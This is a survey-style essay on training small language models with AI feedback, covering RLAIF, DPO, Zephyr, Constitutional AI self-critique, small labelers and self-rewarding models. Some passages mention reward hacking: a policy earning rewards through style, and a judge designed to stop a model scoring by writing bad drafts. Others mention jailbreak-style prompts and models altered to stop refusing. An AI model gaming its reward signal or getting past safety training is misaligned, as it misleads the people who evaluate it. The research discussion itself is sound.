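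Size can still matter within a model family. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) lists AlpacaEval scores for two versions of Xwin-LM, an open model trained with PPO on AI feedback. The 7B version won 87.8 percent of comparisons and the 70B version won 95.6 percent. These are also final scores, so the larger model may have been better from the start without gaining more from the feedback.

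### Answers that the policy never writes

Even with perfect labels, training can't reward an answer that doesn't appear in the data. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a bandit problem, a simplified setting where the policy makes one choice and receives a reward for it. The 100 available actions stand for possible answers to a prompt and are numbered from worst to best. A strong teacher mostly picks actions around 80, while a weak student mostly picks actions around 40.

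For SFT, the student imitates 500,000 of the teacher's actions. For RLAIF, the student produces 500,000 pairs of its own actions, and the action with the higher true reward in each pair is labeled better, so every label is correct. The researchers fit a reward model $r$ to these labels. As in the derivation of DPO, the optimal policy is the student's original policy with each probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so they sum to 1, with $\beta = 0.1$.

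RLAIF improves the student, but SFT gives a higher average reward. An action that the student almost never takes needs an enormous boost.

A worked example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the student's choices follow a bell curve with mean $m=40$ and standard deviation $s=10$, and that the reward rises steadily by $k=0.025$ per action. The new policy is then also a bell curve with the same spread, and its mean is

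$$m+\frac{s^2k}{\beta}=40+\frac{100\times0.025}{0.1}=65$$

Perfect feedback has moved the student from 40 to 65, still well short of the teacher's 80. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.05 would in theory move the student to 90. But of the million actions in the 500,000 pairs, only about 32 would be above 80, and the expected number above 90 would be less than one. The reward model would therefore have to extrapolate to score the actions that the policy was now supposed to take. With 41,000 answers, about as many as the policies generated in the ShareGPT experiments, only one or two would be above 80.

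In the same example, feedback should beat imitation if the student starts at 60 instead of 40, since it would reach 85 with feedback but only the teacher's 80 with SFT. A base model that sometimes writes better answers than its demonstrator can therefore learn through feedback to write them more often. This fits the finding that feedback needs a sufficiently strong base model.

The bandit models the usual pipeline, where the policy writes both answers, better than it models the paper's own experiments, where each pair included an answer by the demonstrator. When GPT-4 was the demonstrator, every prompt used for feedback had a GPT-4 answer in its pair, yet RLAIF still brought almost no benefit over SFT. The DPO loss may explain why these good answers were not enough. It depends only on the difference between the two answers, so training can reduce it by making the policy's own answer less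 likely, without making GPT-4's answer likely enough for the policy to write anything similar.

### Zephyr and Starling

Zephyr-7B, released in October 2023, is the best-known success of large-model feedback with a 7B policy. Its demonstrations also came from a weaker model than its labels did. Tunstall and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 dialogues from UltraChat, a dataset written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then made preference pairs from UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from different models, scored by GPT-4. The preferred answer in each pair was the one with the highest score, and the rejected answer was chosen at random from the other three.

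Training Zephyr took two to four hours on 16 data-center processors. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, Zephyr scored 7.34 and Llama 2 Chat 70B, which Meta had trained with a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, Zephyr won 90.6 percent of comparisons and Llama 2 Chat 70B won 92.7 percent, a difference within the margin of error.

The researchers separated the contributions of the two stages by training Mistral 7B in four ways, with a single pass through each dataset.

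| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| The same, then SFT on UltraFeedback's top-scoring answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Most of the model's ability to chat came from the demonstrations. Without them, the model didn't learn the format of a conversation and filled its answers with the markers that separate the speakers. One pass of DPO over the preference data raised the AlpacaEval score by only 0.4 points, with a standard error of 1.2 on each score, although Tunstall and colleagues describe the benefit of DPO as large on both benchmarks. The final model was trained for three passes, which brought the gain to about five points.

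The model got worse when trained to imitate UltraFeedback's best answers but improved when trained to prefer them. This is evidence against the idea that SFT can always replace feedback. But those answers came from a mix of models, so the test differs from SFT on a single strong model's answers. The Zephyr paper did not test SFT on GPT-4's answers, an approach that did very well in the ShareGPT experiments.

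In one of their examples, a startup invests $8,000 in software in its first year and half as much in the second. The SFT model gives the total as $16,000, while the DPO model correctly gives $12,000. For a third year at half the second year's amount, the DPO model correctly calculates $2,000 but still gives the total as $12,000 instead of $14,000. The researchers chose this example to show the model's strengths, and note that Zephyr is much worse at mathematics and programming than the commercial models of the time.

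A group at UC Berkeley released Starling-7B in 2023. Its feedback came from Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 ranked seven answers to each of 183,000 prompts, producing 3.8 million pairwise comparisons. The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback* reports that training raised the starting model's MT-Bench score from 7.81 to 8.09 and its AlpacaEval score from 88.5 to 92.0 percent.

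Starling's starting model was Openchat 3.5, which was already a capable chat model and, according to The Decoder, was based on Mistral 7B. *Starling LM 7B alpha* (Zhu, 2023) makes the release subject to the terms for data generated by OpenAI and to ShareGPT's privacy practices. OpenAI's models evidently contributed data, but these terms don't show whether the demonstrations used to train Openchat were weaker than GPT-4's labels. Starling is therefore less clear evidence for a mismatch than Zephyr is.

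Gains in percentage points are hard to compare when one model starts with a win rate of 57 percent and another with 88, so the odds of winning are a fairer measure. If a model's win rate rises from 50 to 60 percent, for example, its odds rise from 1 to 1.5.

| Policy | Demonstrations | Labeler | AlpacaEval before feedback | AlpacaEval after feedback | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
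| Mistral 7B, trained by Sharma and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | about 57% | 71.1% | 1.9 |
| Zephyr-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | 85.7% | 90.6% | 1.6 |
| Starling-7B | those used for Openchat 3.5 | GPT-4 | 88.5% | 92.0% | 1.5 |

On this measure, three policies built on Mistral 7B gained similar amounts from GPT-4's feedback, although one gained 14 points and another only 3.5. The policy with the lowest starting score gained the most. GPT-4 also judged all three, so part of each gain may reflect its biases, such as one toward long answers.

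Nexusflow trained a second version, Starling-7B-beta, from a newer release of Openchat 3.5, using PPO and a reward model with 34 billion parameters, much larger than the policy. Nexusflow reports an MT-Bench score of 8.12, only 0.03 above the first Starling, but the comparison is inexact because the two versions started from different models.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (NeurIPS 2024), a broader comparison, tested the components of preference training one at a time. It also found limited benefits from larger reward models, which improved mathematics by up to 5 percent but other abilities only marginally. Better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 percent. PPO also beat DPO by up to 2.5 percent in mathematics, which supports the suspicion that the weak PPO results on ShareGPT came from a lack of computing power.

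### Small models trained since then

Geng and colleagues note that in open recipes from 2024 and 2025, the large model often supplies good answers as well as labels. DPO then exposes the small policy to the large model's writing, much as SFT does, so a gain no longer shows that the labels were responsible.

A Tülu 3 experiment using preference pairs from two small Qwen models suggests that neither the labels nor the answers have to come from a large model at the preference-tuning stage. But the experiment replaced only the preference data, so it doesn't show that an 8B model could do without good demonstrations.

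When a large model writes the answers, a fairly small number of pairs can be enough. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee and colleagues ranked 16,500 pairs of solutions to reasoning problems by how much the two solutions differed in reasoning quality. S1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, wrote one solution in each pair. DPO on the top 1,000 pairs improved the policy on both similar and different tasks, and the top 5,000 did about as well as the full set. Differences in how coherently one step followed from another were the most useful. Needing fewer pairs makes it cheaper to train small policies on large-model feedback, provided that the developer can reliably find the pairs with the largest differences.

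These results don't show whether a small policy gains less than a large one would from the same data. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), an October follow-up, also trained no policy larger than 8 billion parameters. Its theory doesn't depend on model size, and the paper predicts the same mechanism in larger models but leaves that test to future work.

### Do small models lose other abilities?

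AlpacaEval would not show whether a policy had become more pleasant to talk to but worse at everything else. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues) reported this kind of decline in small models in April 2022, eight months before Constitutional AI. The labels in that study came from people, so weak AI labelers did not cause the decline.

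"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (Bai et al., 2022) compares models of different sizes before and after preference training on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and text completion. Without worked examples in the prompt, the small models scored lower after training, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher. With examples, the two large models scored about the same as before training. The paper calls the loss an "alignment tax" and the improvement an "alignment bonus".

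To test programming, the group took models already fine-tuned on Python code and trained them on the same conversational feedback, which contained almost no code. On HumanEval, where a model has to complete a function from its description, the small models again got worse and the larger ones improved. The group left out its 3B model because it couldn't get reinforcement learning to run stably on it.

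They connect these results with earlier evidence that larger models are less prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task erases what a model learned before. They also note that two features of the experiment may have disadvantaged small models. Most of the conversations in the feedback data came from 52B models, so the small policies learned from judgments about text unlike their own. Some of the tests were multiple-choice, a format that tends to help large models and hurt small ones. Preference training also narrows the range of answers a model gives, which can lower its score on rigidly formatted tests even if it still has the knowledge.

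Later results with 7B and 8B models don't show a general loss of this kind. Zephyr scored higher than Mistral's own instruction-tuned 7B model on all four academic benchmarks Tunstall and colleagues used, including 61.4 against 55.4 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But they didn't report these scores for Zephyr before DPO, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. Starling's creators say feedback mainly improved helpfulness and safety and did not improve basic abilities. The clearest evidence comes from Geng and colleagues, whose 8B models kept or slightly improved their average benchmark scores.

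Developers now train small base models on far more text than they did in 2022, so a 7B model from 2023 starts with more ability. The Anthropic models also went into reinforcement learning without a normal SFT stage, while Zephyr and Tülu 3 had one. OpenAI had already reduced the loss of abilities in InstructGPT by mixing ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning. None of these experiments varies the size of the policy while keeping modern data and methods fixed, so it is unclear which change mattered most, or whether models well below 7B still lose abilities.

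Longer training can also make a 7B model worse. Zephyr had almost memorized its training pairs after one pass of DPO on UltraFeedback, but further passes still improved its chat scores. When Tunstall and colleagues ran more than one pass of SFT first, longer DPO training lowered the scores.

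## Self-critique and revision in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters

In the supervised stage of Constitutional AI, the model writes its own training examples by criticizing and rewriting its answers. This is harder for a small model than labeling, because the model has to produce good text as well as recognize it. Any flaws in the rewritten answers become part of the training data.

Bai and colleagues give the example of a person who wants to hack into a neighbor's wifi. The helpful model first recommends an app. The researchers then use a fixed instruction to ask the model how its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal, and the model replies that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal. They use a second fixed instruction to ask for a rewrite without the harmful content, and the model advises against the idea and mentions the legal risk. The training example contains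 the original question and the rewritten answer, but not the critique.

The two instructions together form one principle. Bai and colleagues drew a principle at random for each round and ran four rounds per prompt, although the first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. They fine-tuned on the rewrites from all four rounds and, to preserve helpfulness, on the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

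"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" also tested whether the critique is necessary by asking models to rewrite their answers without one. Critiques generally made small models' rewrites less harmful but made almost no difference for large models, whereas in the labeling test, written reasoning had helped the larger models most. Even the 52B model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its rewrites were generally less harmful than the original answers. An inaccurate critique can apparently still help, perhaps because any discussion of harm steers the rewrite.

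### How flaws reach the preference stage

If the fine-tuned model has learned to end its answers with a row of emojis, both answers in a preference pair will often have them, because the model writes both. Even a perfect labeler can't select against the emojis in those pairs, and the KL penalty helps preserve them.

A developer can also skip the labeler and treat the rewrite as better than the original answer. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) describes pairs built this way with Mistral-7B-Instruct. Some rewrites began with phrases like "sure, here is a revised response". Since only the preferred answers contain such phrases, training would reward them. The team added worked examples to the prompt to prevent this. They found that such examples, a good system prompt or a clean-up of the answers was necessary "especially for small models".

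*contextual constitutional ai*, an experiment with a later version of Mistral-7B-Instruct, points out that a rewrite can address everything in the critique and still be a harmful answer to the original question. For example, a randomly drawn principle about sexism does little to fix a harmful answer about poisons. The experiment was therefore designed to choose principles that suit the prompt.

### Llama 3 8B and the repeated goodbyes

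Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, ran both stages on Llama 3 8B. Zhang first taught the model to follow instructions using the public Alpaca-GPT4 dataset. The model then answered provocative questions from Anthropic's data, criticized its answers and rewrote them, which produced about 10,000 training examples. After fine-tuning on these, it gave two new answers to each question, and GPT-4o picked the less harmful one. Zhang trained the final model with DPO on 5,000 of these pairs.

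Harmful prompts from the HEx-PHI test set succeeded 42 percent of the time against the final model, down from 71 percent for the instruction-tuned model. But the average score on MT-Bench also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10.

Zhang suggests that the model became less helpful because it refused some toxic questions. This can't explain much of the loss, since most MT-Bench questions are ordinary requests for help with tasks such as writing, mathematics and programming. Most of the loss occurred on the follow-up to each question, where scores fell from 5.28 to 4.28, compared with a fall from 6.84 to 6.63 for the first answer. Zhang describes fine-tuning on single questions with rewritten answers, without the ordinary helpful examples that Bai and colleagues mixed in, so the model may have become worse at continuing a conversation.

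The model also had trouble ending its answers. In one example, it repeatedly invited further questions and wished the user a great day, with a smiley each time. Zhang calls this model collapse and attributes it to the rewrites, many of which contained repeated emojis. Zhang thinks the model learned to repeat emojis and then generalized to repeating whole sentences. The labels are unlikely to be the cause, because they came from GPT-4o.

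Zhang also argues that a larger model would have told the emojis apart from meaningful text, and concludes that self-improvement is an emergent property, meaning one that appears only in sufficiently large models. However, Zhang didn't train a larger model on the same rewrites, or retrain Llama on cleaned ones. Zhang compares Llama only with Anthropic's 52B model, which had different training data and learned from rewrites by a model trained on human feedback. The 52B model also started repeating stock phrases when reinforcement learning ran too long.

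A model will also keep adding closing lines if it hasn't learned to produce the token that ends an answer, and a mistake in formatting the training data can cause that at any model size. The link between size and self-improvement is therefore a conjecture, although later work already cites the experiment as evidence about small models. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), for example, cites it for the claim that synthetic data can make smaller models collapse.

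### Training on a model's own text

Model collapse usually refers to something slower. Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues (2024), in *Learning by Surprise*, define it as a decline over many rounds in which a model writes text and then trains on it. If $\Delta_j(x)$ is the distance between the model's text and real text after round $j$, on some quality $x$ such as diversity, collapse means that

$$\Delta_j(x)>\Delta_{j-1}(x)\quad\text{for many } j$$

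Zhang's model trained on its own rewrites only once, so the experiment can't show a decline over repeated rounds of training. Repetitive output after a single round is better described as overfitting to flawed examples.

Research on model collapse supports cleaning the rewrites. Gambetta and colleagues had four language models continue the openings of human-written documents, trained each model on its own continuations, and repeated the process. The models came to put most of their probability on a few tokens and got worse at choosing sensible continuations. Training on the most predictable documents made the decline worse, while training on the least predictable ones worked about as well as training on human text. A long row of identical emojis is very predictable, so removing it should help a model of any size.

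Hugging Face obtained better results with a 7B model in February 2024, more than a year before Zhang's paper. Mistral-7B-Instruct generated the answers, critiques and rewrites for about 42,600 of Anthropic's prompts. The team then trained the base version of Mistral 7B, using half of this data for SFT and half for preference pairs. During SFT they also mixed in UltraChat, a set of helpful dialogues that was also used to train Zephyr.

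Adding a small share of the rewrites raised the MT-Bench score after SFT from about 6.25 to 6.38, and larger shares raised it further. DPO made the scores more variable but didn't clearly lower them. The trained model avoided harmful content on all ten test prompts, compared with five for a model trained without the rewrites. When the prompt included a well-known text for bypassing safety training, the trained model avoided harmful content on five prompts and the other model on one.

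Ten prompts are too few to measure safety precisely, and Hugging Face suspects that the MT-Bench gain came from how well Mistral-7B-Instruct writes in general. Even so, the result shows that a 7B model can produce usable rewrites. Zhang's lower scores could come from the weaker model used to write the rewrites, the lack of helpful examples or the flaws in the rewrites, and none of these follows from size alone.

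### Models that overlook the harm

The loop also fails if the model doesn't detect problems in its first answer. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) tested this step separately, without fine-tuning on the results. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1, which is built on Llama 3.1 8B and reasons in writing before it answers. They first altered all four models to stop them from refusing harmful requests, since a refusal would leave nothing to correct.

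Each model answered 90 harmful prompts, criticized its answers and rewrote them. The two Llama-based models' rewrites were much less harmful than their first answers, and the DeepSeek version produced no harmful rewrites in several categories. Gemma and Qwen improved little. Their critiques often failed to identify the harm, and some even included suggestions for improving a harmful answer. When Llama 3.1's rewrite was still harmful, its critique had often identified the problem, but the rewrite only added a warning and left the harmful content in place.

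All four models still did fairly well on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of whether a model can recognize unsafe behavior. On the questions about illegal activities, the altered Gemma scored 81.3 percent and the altered Qwen 82.1 percent. The DeepSeek version scored only 77.4 percent, although it was the best at correcting itself. Evidently, a model that can recognize harm among given options may not point it out in its own answer.

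Removing the refusals confounds the comparison between models because it also affected other behavior. On a test of everyday moral judgment where guessing scores about 50 percent, Qwen's score fell from 73.7 to 53.7 percent. Chacón Menke and Tan found that the modified model almost always answered "no" when asked whether an action was wrong. Such a model will find little to criticize, so the result is weak evidence about the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B.

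The same explanation works less well for Gemma, which lost only two points on the moral test and still scored far above both Llama-based models. But Gemma had a different prompt. The other three models received a system prompt that cast them as ethical evaluators. Gemma 2 doesn't support system prompts, and when the researchers tried putting the text in the ordinary prompt, its answers became more harmful.

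They attribute the differences to architecture and reasoning ability. But the models also differ in training data, and the two successful ones share a base model. All four have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so model size can't explain why only two succeeded.

*Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this confound by leaving the model unaltered and using unusual principles, such as including a historical parallel from outside the West. Models scored their own answers from 1 to 5 on each principle and rewrote only those with a score below 3. On Anthropic's provocative conversations, Mistral-7B-Instruct's rate of violations fell from 13.8 to 7.7 percent, as judged by GPT-4.1.

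The 7B model removed about 45 percent of its violations. With the same method, GPT-4.1-mini removed about 81 percent and Claude 3.5 Haiku about 64 percent. In a separate comparison of three sizes of GPT-4.1, though, the smallest model gained the most. A weaker model may make more mistakes that are easy to fix, so it could improve more even if it misses a larger share of them.

### Larger models as writers

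Later projects often have a larger model write the preferred answers. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used principles to give Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B personalities such as sarcastic or caring. The principles are written in the first person, and the method has no critique step. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers each prompt in character, while the small model answers without instructions. DPO then trains the small model to prefer GLM's answer.

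The small model trains on its own text only after this. It writes 10,000 reflections on its character, including letters and biographies of itself, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues found that the conversations were much more varied than the reflections and made collapse less severe. They also tested whether a model would stay in character after a first answer written by the original, untrained model. A classifier that identifies the personality scored 0.79 for Llama before the model trained on its own text and 0.95 afterward, where 1 is perfect. The other two models also improved.

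They report no loss of general ability, except in models trained to have a personality designed to mislead. This slightly understates the losses, since Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to about 47.5 percent with both of the benign personalities they tested. Most other changes were small, though Qwen improved by more than 10 points on a test of common sense. Training on self-written text didn't ruin these models, the smallest of which has 4 billion parameters.

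*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to get better at critique and revision. The small model writes a draft, and GPT-4.1 writes the critique and the rewrite. After SFT on these examples, the small model writes all three parts itself. Reinforcement learning rewards it when a judge prefers the rewrite to the draft. The judge also compares the draft with the untrained model's answer, so that the model can't earn rewards by writing bad drafts and then fixing them.

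| Work | Small models trained | Critiques | Rewritten or preferred answers | Choice of the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Llama 3 8B | the same model | the same model in SFT and DPO | GPT-4o |
| Hugging Face | Mistral 7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct | the rewrite always wins |
| Maiya and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 4B | none | GLM 4.5 Air | GLM's answer always wins |
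| Bell and colleagues, Reflect-Reasoning | Olmo 3 7B, Tulu 3 8B, Mistral 7B | GPT-4.1, then the small model | GPT-4.1, then the small model | GPT models, or Tulu 3 8B in one test |

Claude Opus 4.8 compared the answers of the trained Tulu 3 8B with those of the original model, which had the same principles in its prompt. After SFT on GPT-4.1's critiques and rewrites, the trained model won 78.2 percent of the comparisons. Reinforcement learning with a GPT judge then raised this to 94.7 percent. Using the original Tulu 3 8B as the judge instead gave about two thirds of that gain, for a win rate of 89.2 percent. Most of the improvement over 50 percent therefore came from imitating GPT-4.1, but the small model could improve further using its own judgments.

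The trained models write longer answers, which judges may favor. To check this, Bell and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones prompted to criticize and revise. They found similar win rates when they kept only the pairs in which the trained model's answer was shorter. In a smaller test with human judges, the majority preferred the trained Tulu's answers in 85 percent of comparisons.

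They also trained two models with 27 and 32 billion parameters. Tulu 3 8B won 86.9 percent of comparisons against its own untrained version, which was prompted to criticize and revise. This was slightly more than either larger model won against its own untrained version. Within the Olmo family, the 32B model won 84.5 percent and the 7B model 66.8 percent. Much of that gap seems to come from how often the untrained models chose to revise. When both the trained and untrained versions had revised their answers, the 32B model won 58.6 percent and the 7B model 55.0 percent, a difference well within the margin of error.

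## When a small or same-size labeler is good enough

Several experiments later than those in which LLaMA-7B failed as a labeler got good results from labelers of that size or much smaller. Lee and colleagues ran one of the first, the summarization test in which PaLM 2 XS was both the labeler and the policy.

### Same-size labeling on Reddit summaries

People preferred the resulting policy's summaries to those of the SFT model 68 percent of the time, against 71 percent for the policy trained on PaLM 2 L's labels. Lee and colleagues found that this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but the results are also consistent with a true difference of up to about six points. After the correction for length, each policy won 59 percent of its comparisons.

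The table also includes labels from PaLM 2 L with the short prompt and labels from people. The figures in brackets come from a separate round of human evaluation.

| Labels | Label agreement | Reward model accuracy | Win rate over SFT | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS, detailed prompt with reasoning | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 L, detailed prompt with reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71% (67%) | 59% (63%) |
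| PaLM 2 L, short prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% | (63%) | (59%) |
| People | – | 79.3% | 73% | 61% |

The same labeling method scored 71 percent in one round and 67 percent in the other. This four-point difference is larger than the three-point gap between the two labelers, so that gap means little here.

The small labeler succeeded partly because training a reward model averages out some of the labeling errors. The reward model trained on PaLM 2 XS's labels agreed with people on 66.4 percent of held-out pairs, compared with 62.7 percent for the labels themselves. With PaLM 2 L, the reward model did worse than its labels, and the 15-point gap between the labelers shrank to 8 points between their reward models. Labelers and reward models were tested on different pairs, so the comparison is rough. But much of PaLM 2 XS's error came from position bias, which a reward model can average out. If the errors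 were random, the roughly 92,000 pairs in OpenAI's dataset, labeled with 62.7 percent accuracy, would provide about as much information as 5,900 correctly labeled pairs. That may be enough for a task as narrow as summarizing Reddit posts.

The SFT model was also easy to improve on. It had learned to imitate the reference summaries in the Reddit data, and raters preferred the main RLAIF policy's summaries to those references 79 percent of the time. The main RLAIF policy also wrote longer summaries, averaging 164 characters to the SFT model's 132. Correcting for length lowered the same-size policy's win rate against the SFT model from 68 percent to 59, which halved its lead over an even split. A labeler that mostly recognized fuller summaries could therefore have produced much of the gain. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither human nor AI labels led to a meaningful improvement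 after correcting for length.

Reward model accuracy was a poor predictor of the final policy's quality. PaLM 2 L's short-prompt labels produced a more accurate reward model than its detailed-prompt labels (77.9 versus 74.2 percent), yet people preferred the detailed-prompt policy in 59 percent of direct comparisons. One possible reason, as with Yang and colleagues' reward models, is that the test pairs came from other models. The 8-point accuracy gap between the two labelers' reward models therefore didn't necessarily mean that one policy would be better.

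Lee and colleagues also used a safeguard that didn't depend on the labels. They took four promising checkpoints from each run, had a language model compare the checkpoints' summaries with the SFT model's, and read about a dozen examples themselves before choosing a checkpoint. Yang and colleagues chose their training settings without such a check.

### A 125-million-parameter labeler

Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, used a much smaller labeler, OPT-125M, a 2022 Meta model with 125 million parameters. A model that small would be unlikely to follow a labeling prompt, and they didn't use one. They split about 100,000 of Anthropic's human-labeled pairs in half and trained the labeler on one half, first with SFT on the preferred answers and then with DPO. They hid the human labels on the other half and had the labeler choose the better answer in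 each pair.

The labeler picks the answer that its own DPO training made relatively more likely, using the reward implied by that training. It therefore acts as a tiny reward model, and Tao and Li found that an ordinary reward model of the same size worked equally well.

They then trained larger policies on these labels and compared them with policies trained on the hidden human labels. A separate reward model, built on Mistral 7B, scored the policies' answers. The table shows the results for a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, which scored about 2.2 before any fine-tuning.

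| Labeler | How it learned to label | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | about 50,000 human-labeled pairs | 4.84 |
| OPT-1.3B | the same pairs | 4.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | the same pairs | 4.91 |
| GPT-4 | a prompt only | 4.52 |
| People | – | 4.63 |

The labeler's size made almost no difference once it had trained on human choices. The 125M labeler also matched or beat human labels for policies built on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. But the ranking within the table is not reliable. Tao and Li repeated the experiment with five random splits of the data and reported variances of 0.12 for the small labeler and 0.14 for human labels. These correspond to standard deviations of about 0.35, which is larger than OPT-125M's 0.32 lead over GPT-4. When GPT-4 judged answers to 100 prompts, the policies trained on the small labeler's choices and on human labels did about equally well.

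Trained on only a sixteenth of the human labels, or roughly 6,000 pairs, the small labeler produced a policy that scored 4.31, compared with 4.37 for human labels. It can therefore stretch a modest amount of human feedback, but this result doesn't show that a small model could label without any.

### Errors that cost little

OPT-125M agreed with the human labels on 60.6 percent of pairs, slightly less than PaLM 2 XS did on its easier pairs. To find out why this was enough, Tao and Li gave the policy human labels with 39.4 percent flipped at random, which produces the same agreement rate. The policy's score dropped from 4.84 to 3.91.

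The difference lies in which pairs the labeler got wrong. When it agreed with people, the separate reward model scored the preferred answer 2.27 points higher than the rejected one on average. When it disagreed, its choice scored only 0.36 points lower than the human choice on average, and scored higher in 44.3 percent of cases. Across all pairs, the labeler's preferred answers scored 1.23 points higher than the rejected ones, compared with 1.52 points for human labels. Randomly flipping human labels until 60.6 percent still agreed would reduce that 1.52-point gap to $(2\times0.606-1)\times1.52$, or about 0.32 points. The small labeler therefore kept about 80 percent of the human gap, compared with about 20 percent for random flips at the same agreement rate.

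In one example, the annotator and the labeler disagreed about how to answer a person who asked which vegetables have the most health benefits. The annotator preferred a response that only asked whether the person meant nutrients, while the labeler preferred one that named kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage. Most people would probably agree with the labeler.

Another example shows the limits of this evidence. One answer to why weight affects alcohol tolerance was that heavier people may tolerate less alcohol, which is generally backwards. The labeler preferred it to a confused answer about alcohol being stored as fat, and the separate reward model also scored it higher. Both may favor answers that sound informed. Tao and Li did not have people evaluate the trained policies, so a bias that the labeler shares with the reward model or GPT-4 would look like an improvement.

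### Small reward models with better data

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) later used far more data in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, training eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 26 million preference pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. Several build on Qwen 3, the family whose 8B model Norman and colleagues tested as a prompted judge, so comparing the two sets of scores shows roughly what training adds.

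| Model | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B, prompted | 82.9% | 64.5% |
| Reward model from Qwen 3 0.6B | 85.2% | 67.6% |
| Reward model from Qwen 3 8B | 93.7% | 73.4% |
| Reward model from Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4% | 80.0% |

The trained 0.6B model does at least as well as a prompted model with 13 times as many parameters. But the two groups ran the benchmarks differently, and a three-point difference on JudgeBench is within the margin of error. The best 8B reward model matches the frontier judges of early 2026 on RewardBench but is still about 15 points behind them on JudgeBench.

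Within each family, larger reward models score higher. Across seven benchmarks, the Qwen reward models average 70.9 percent at 0.6B, 75.2 at 1.7B, 77.8 at 4B and 79.3 at 8B. The 1.7B version beats the best earlier open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters and averages 73.8. But the Llama 3.1 8B version averages 85.8, so switching from Qwen to Llama at 8B raises the average more than going from 1.7B to 8B within the Qwen family.

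The smallest models are most easily misled by style. RM-Bench, another of the seven benchmarks, includes hard pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. The 0.6B model picked the better answer in 54.8 percent of these pairs, not much above chance, compared with 70.1 percent for the Qwen 8B version and 86.5 percent for the Llama 8B version. A policy trained against the 0.6B model could probably earn rewards easily through presentation.

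People supplied a crucial part of the data. Annotators checked preference pairs using search engines, AI assistants and code execution, and a group of strong language models labeled more pairs with similar human-checked examples in the prompt. In a test of one round of this process, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the initial data. Liu and colleagues therefore showed that a small model can store and apply good preferences, but those preferences came partly from people and larger models.

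### Models that grade their own answers

A model that labels its own answers over several rounds needs less outside help. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known version with Llama 2 70B, which is not a small model. The researchers first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 grading examples. The model had written the grading examples itself, and the researchers kept only those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as humans had.

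In each round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer out of 5 three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades became a preference pair, and DPO on these pairs produced the model for the next round. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.9 percent before the self-graded rounds to 15.4 percent after the first and 20.4 percent after the second. The model's grades also agreed better with human rankings as training went on. Here too the researchers used an outside check, using comparisons by Anthropic's Claude 2 to decide when to stop each round.

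*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeats the experiment with Llama 3 8B Instruct and adds a step to improve the model's grading. The model grades the same answer several times, compares the gradings in pairs to decide which is more accurate, and also trains on those preferences. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length.

| Stage | Self-rewarding | With training in grading |
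|---|---|---|
| After SFT on grading examples | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Plain self-rewarding improved the model for three rounds but added only 0.6 points in the fourth. With training in grading, the model gained another 4 points in that round. Over the four rounds, plain self-rewarding multiplied the model's odds by 1.6, and the version with grading training multiplied them by 1.9. GPT-4's labels had multiplied the odds of the Mistral-based policies by 1.5 to 1.9, although on an older version of the benchmark. A rival method that starts from the same 8B model but uses an external reward model, trained on a large set of human and GPT-4 preferences, reached 38.8 percent.

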